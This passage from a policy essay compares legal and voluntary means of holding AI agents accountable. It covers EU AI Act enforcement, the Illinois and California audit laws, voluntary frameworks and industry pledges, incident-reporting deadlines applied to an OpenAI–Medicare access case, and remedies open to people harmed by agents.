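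There is still a good case for keeping a duty like Article 14. Repealing it would leave flawed systems in use and remove the legal reason to build a stop function and to give someone the authority to use it. Green mainly objects to using untested oversight as a justification. A regulator could address that by requiring the stop function in every high-risk system but giving deployers no credit for human review until tests with planted errors showed that reviewers catch them. The manager who set the reviewers' workload would then have to answer for a failed test.

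The closest equivalent to Green's proposal in the AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies and some private companies must carry out before using certain high-risk systems. The assessment does not require public approval, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many high-risk uses, including employment management systems, are exempt from it. They also describe it as a one-off or periodic exercise, but an agent's behaviour may change after an assessment.

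Public bodies already have trouble with oversight of this kind. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on a literature review and interviews with civil servants, finds that governments rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals. According to the paper, agents increase the existing need for continuous supervision, closer links between governance and operations, and coordination between departments. A privacy office and a security team could each approve one of the two permissions that together leaked the deal, without either considering the combination. Green's review would have the same weakness unless it were repeated for each new tool or permission.

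### Who checks from outside

Under the AI Act, providers mostly assess their own systems before selling them, and authorities can investigate afterwards. National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems that a company builds on its own model. Authorities can demand documentation and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, and inspect premises without notice. They can also order a company to withdraw a system. Breaches of the duties on providers and deployers can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

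These are strong powers, but using them takes expertise. The AI Office had about 125 staff across six units in late 2025, and enforcement is only part of their work. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles, while METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, offers $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for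 the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may ban note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

The audit tests whether a developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which requires it to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor can find that a developer failed to follow its framework, but has no explicit duty to judge whether the framework was adequate. A vague framework is easier to comply with. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. And it requires developers to publish a reason for any material change to their framework, which makes it harder to weaken one quietly.

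The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is only 0.6 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Finding suitable auditors may prove harder than paying for them. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. California and New York have similar laws on the most advanced models, but neither requires an audit.

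California instead regulates the auditors. Under a law enacted in September 2026 and summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case for prosecution or other enforcement. The first Illinois audits are due a year before California must have its register in place.

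A second California law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to a press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. An analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the proposed assessors as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Such assessments would address the main gap in the Illinois audit if the assessors have enough access to the system to judge it.

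The official documents written specifically for agents are voluntary. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. In February 2026, the American standards body NIST announced an initiative on agent standards, covering industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Both can give auditors something to test against, but neither requires an audit.

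Leading AI companies have also made promises of their own. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could find a problem months before an annual audit. But the company decides what to show the evaluator, as OpenAI did when it agreed the scope of METR's investigation.

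| Measure | Who checks | Access | Sanction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities and the AI Office | Documents, datasets, premises; source code under conditions | Withdrawal; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Illinois audit | Auditor hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | From January 2028 |
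| California register (AB 1405) | State agency, which checks auditors | Investigation of alleged violations | Removal from the register; referral | By January 2029 |
| Singapore framework | The organisation itself | No outside right of access | None | Published January 2026 |
| NIST initiative | Nobody; it develops standards | None | None | Announced February 2026 |
| White House accord | Outside auditor | No legal right of access | None that a court can enforce | Signed September 2026 |
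| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators | Whatever the laboratory grants | Loss of reputation | Pledged September 2026 |

### The Medicare case

A forum can act on an incident only after learning of it. In a 2026 case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

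By Bovens's definition, accountability to the government could begin only on 10 September, when ministers could first ask for an explanation and reconsider their dealings with the company. Public questioning followed at the hearing 26 days later. A parliamentary committee can question witnesses and publish its judgement, but it cannot fine a company or award compensation. If personal information was exposed, Australia's privacy regulator can investigate complaints and order compensation.

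American reporting deadlines are tighter. Illinois will give developers 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe a critical safety incident has occurred. Even if OpenAI had found out on 31 August, that limit would have required a report by 3 September, a week before the government was told. California's 15-day limit would have expired between 16 August and 15 September, depending on when OpenAI found out.

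But neither deadline would necessarily have applied, even if the case had arisen in those states. The Illinois General Assembly defined a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. Someone could read a health scheme's records without causing any of these. A short deadline helps only if the definition of an incident includes the harms that agents are likely to cause.

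### What an affected person can obtain

These laws offer little direct help to a person harmed by an agent. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Illinois law creates a private right to sue, though both leave existing legal remedies in place. Their fines go to public authorities. An affected person can use these laws to obtain information or start an investigation, but has to seek compensation through other laws.

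Someone rejected by the recruitment agent will have the most options. From December 2027, the employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in hiring decisions, and a rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role. The applicant can also complain to a market surveillance authority, which can order changes if it finds a breach but does not decide who should have got the job.

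European data protection law already offers more. It restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and where it allows them, people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. They can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. An employer might try to avoid the restriction by having someone approve each rejection, the kind of nominal oversight Green criticises. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that an automated score can itself be a restricted decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, an agent's ranking might count as the decision if the employer nearly always follows it.

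The EU has also revised its product liability rules, which will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not companies' lost business.

The client with the leaked deal can make little use of the new laws because it is a company, its loss is commercial, and the reporting agent is probably not a high-risk system. Its best hope is an ordinary claim for breach of contract or confidence against the company that held its data. That company could then try to recover the cost from the deployer. A court may order the company to hand over its logs, but the AI Act's record-keeping rules would not have required it to keep any for this agent.
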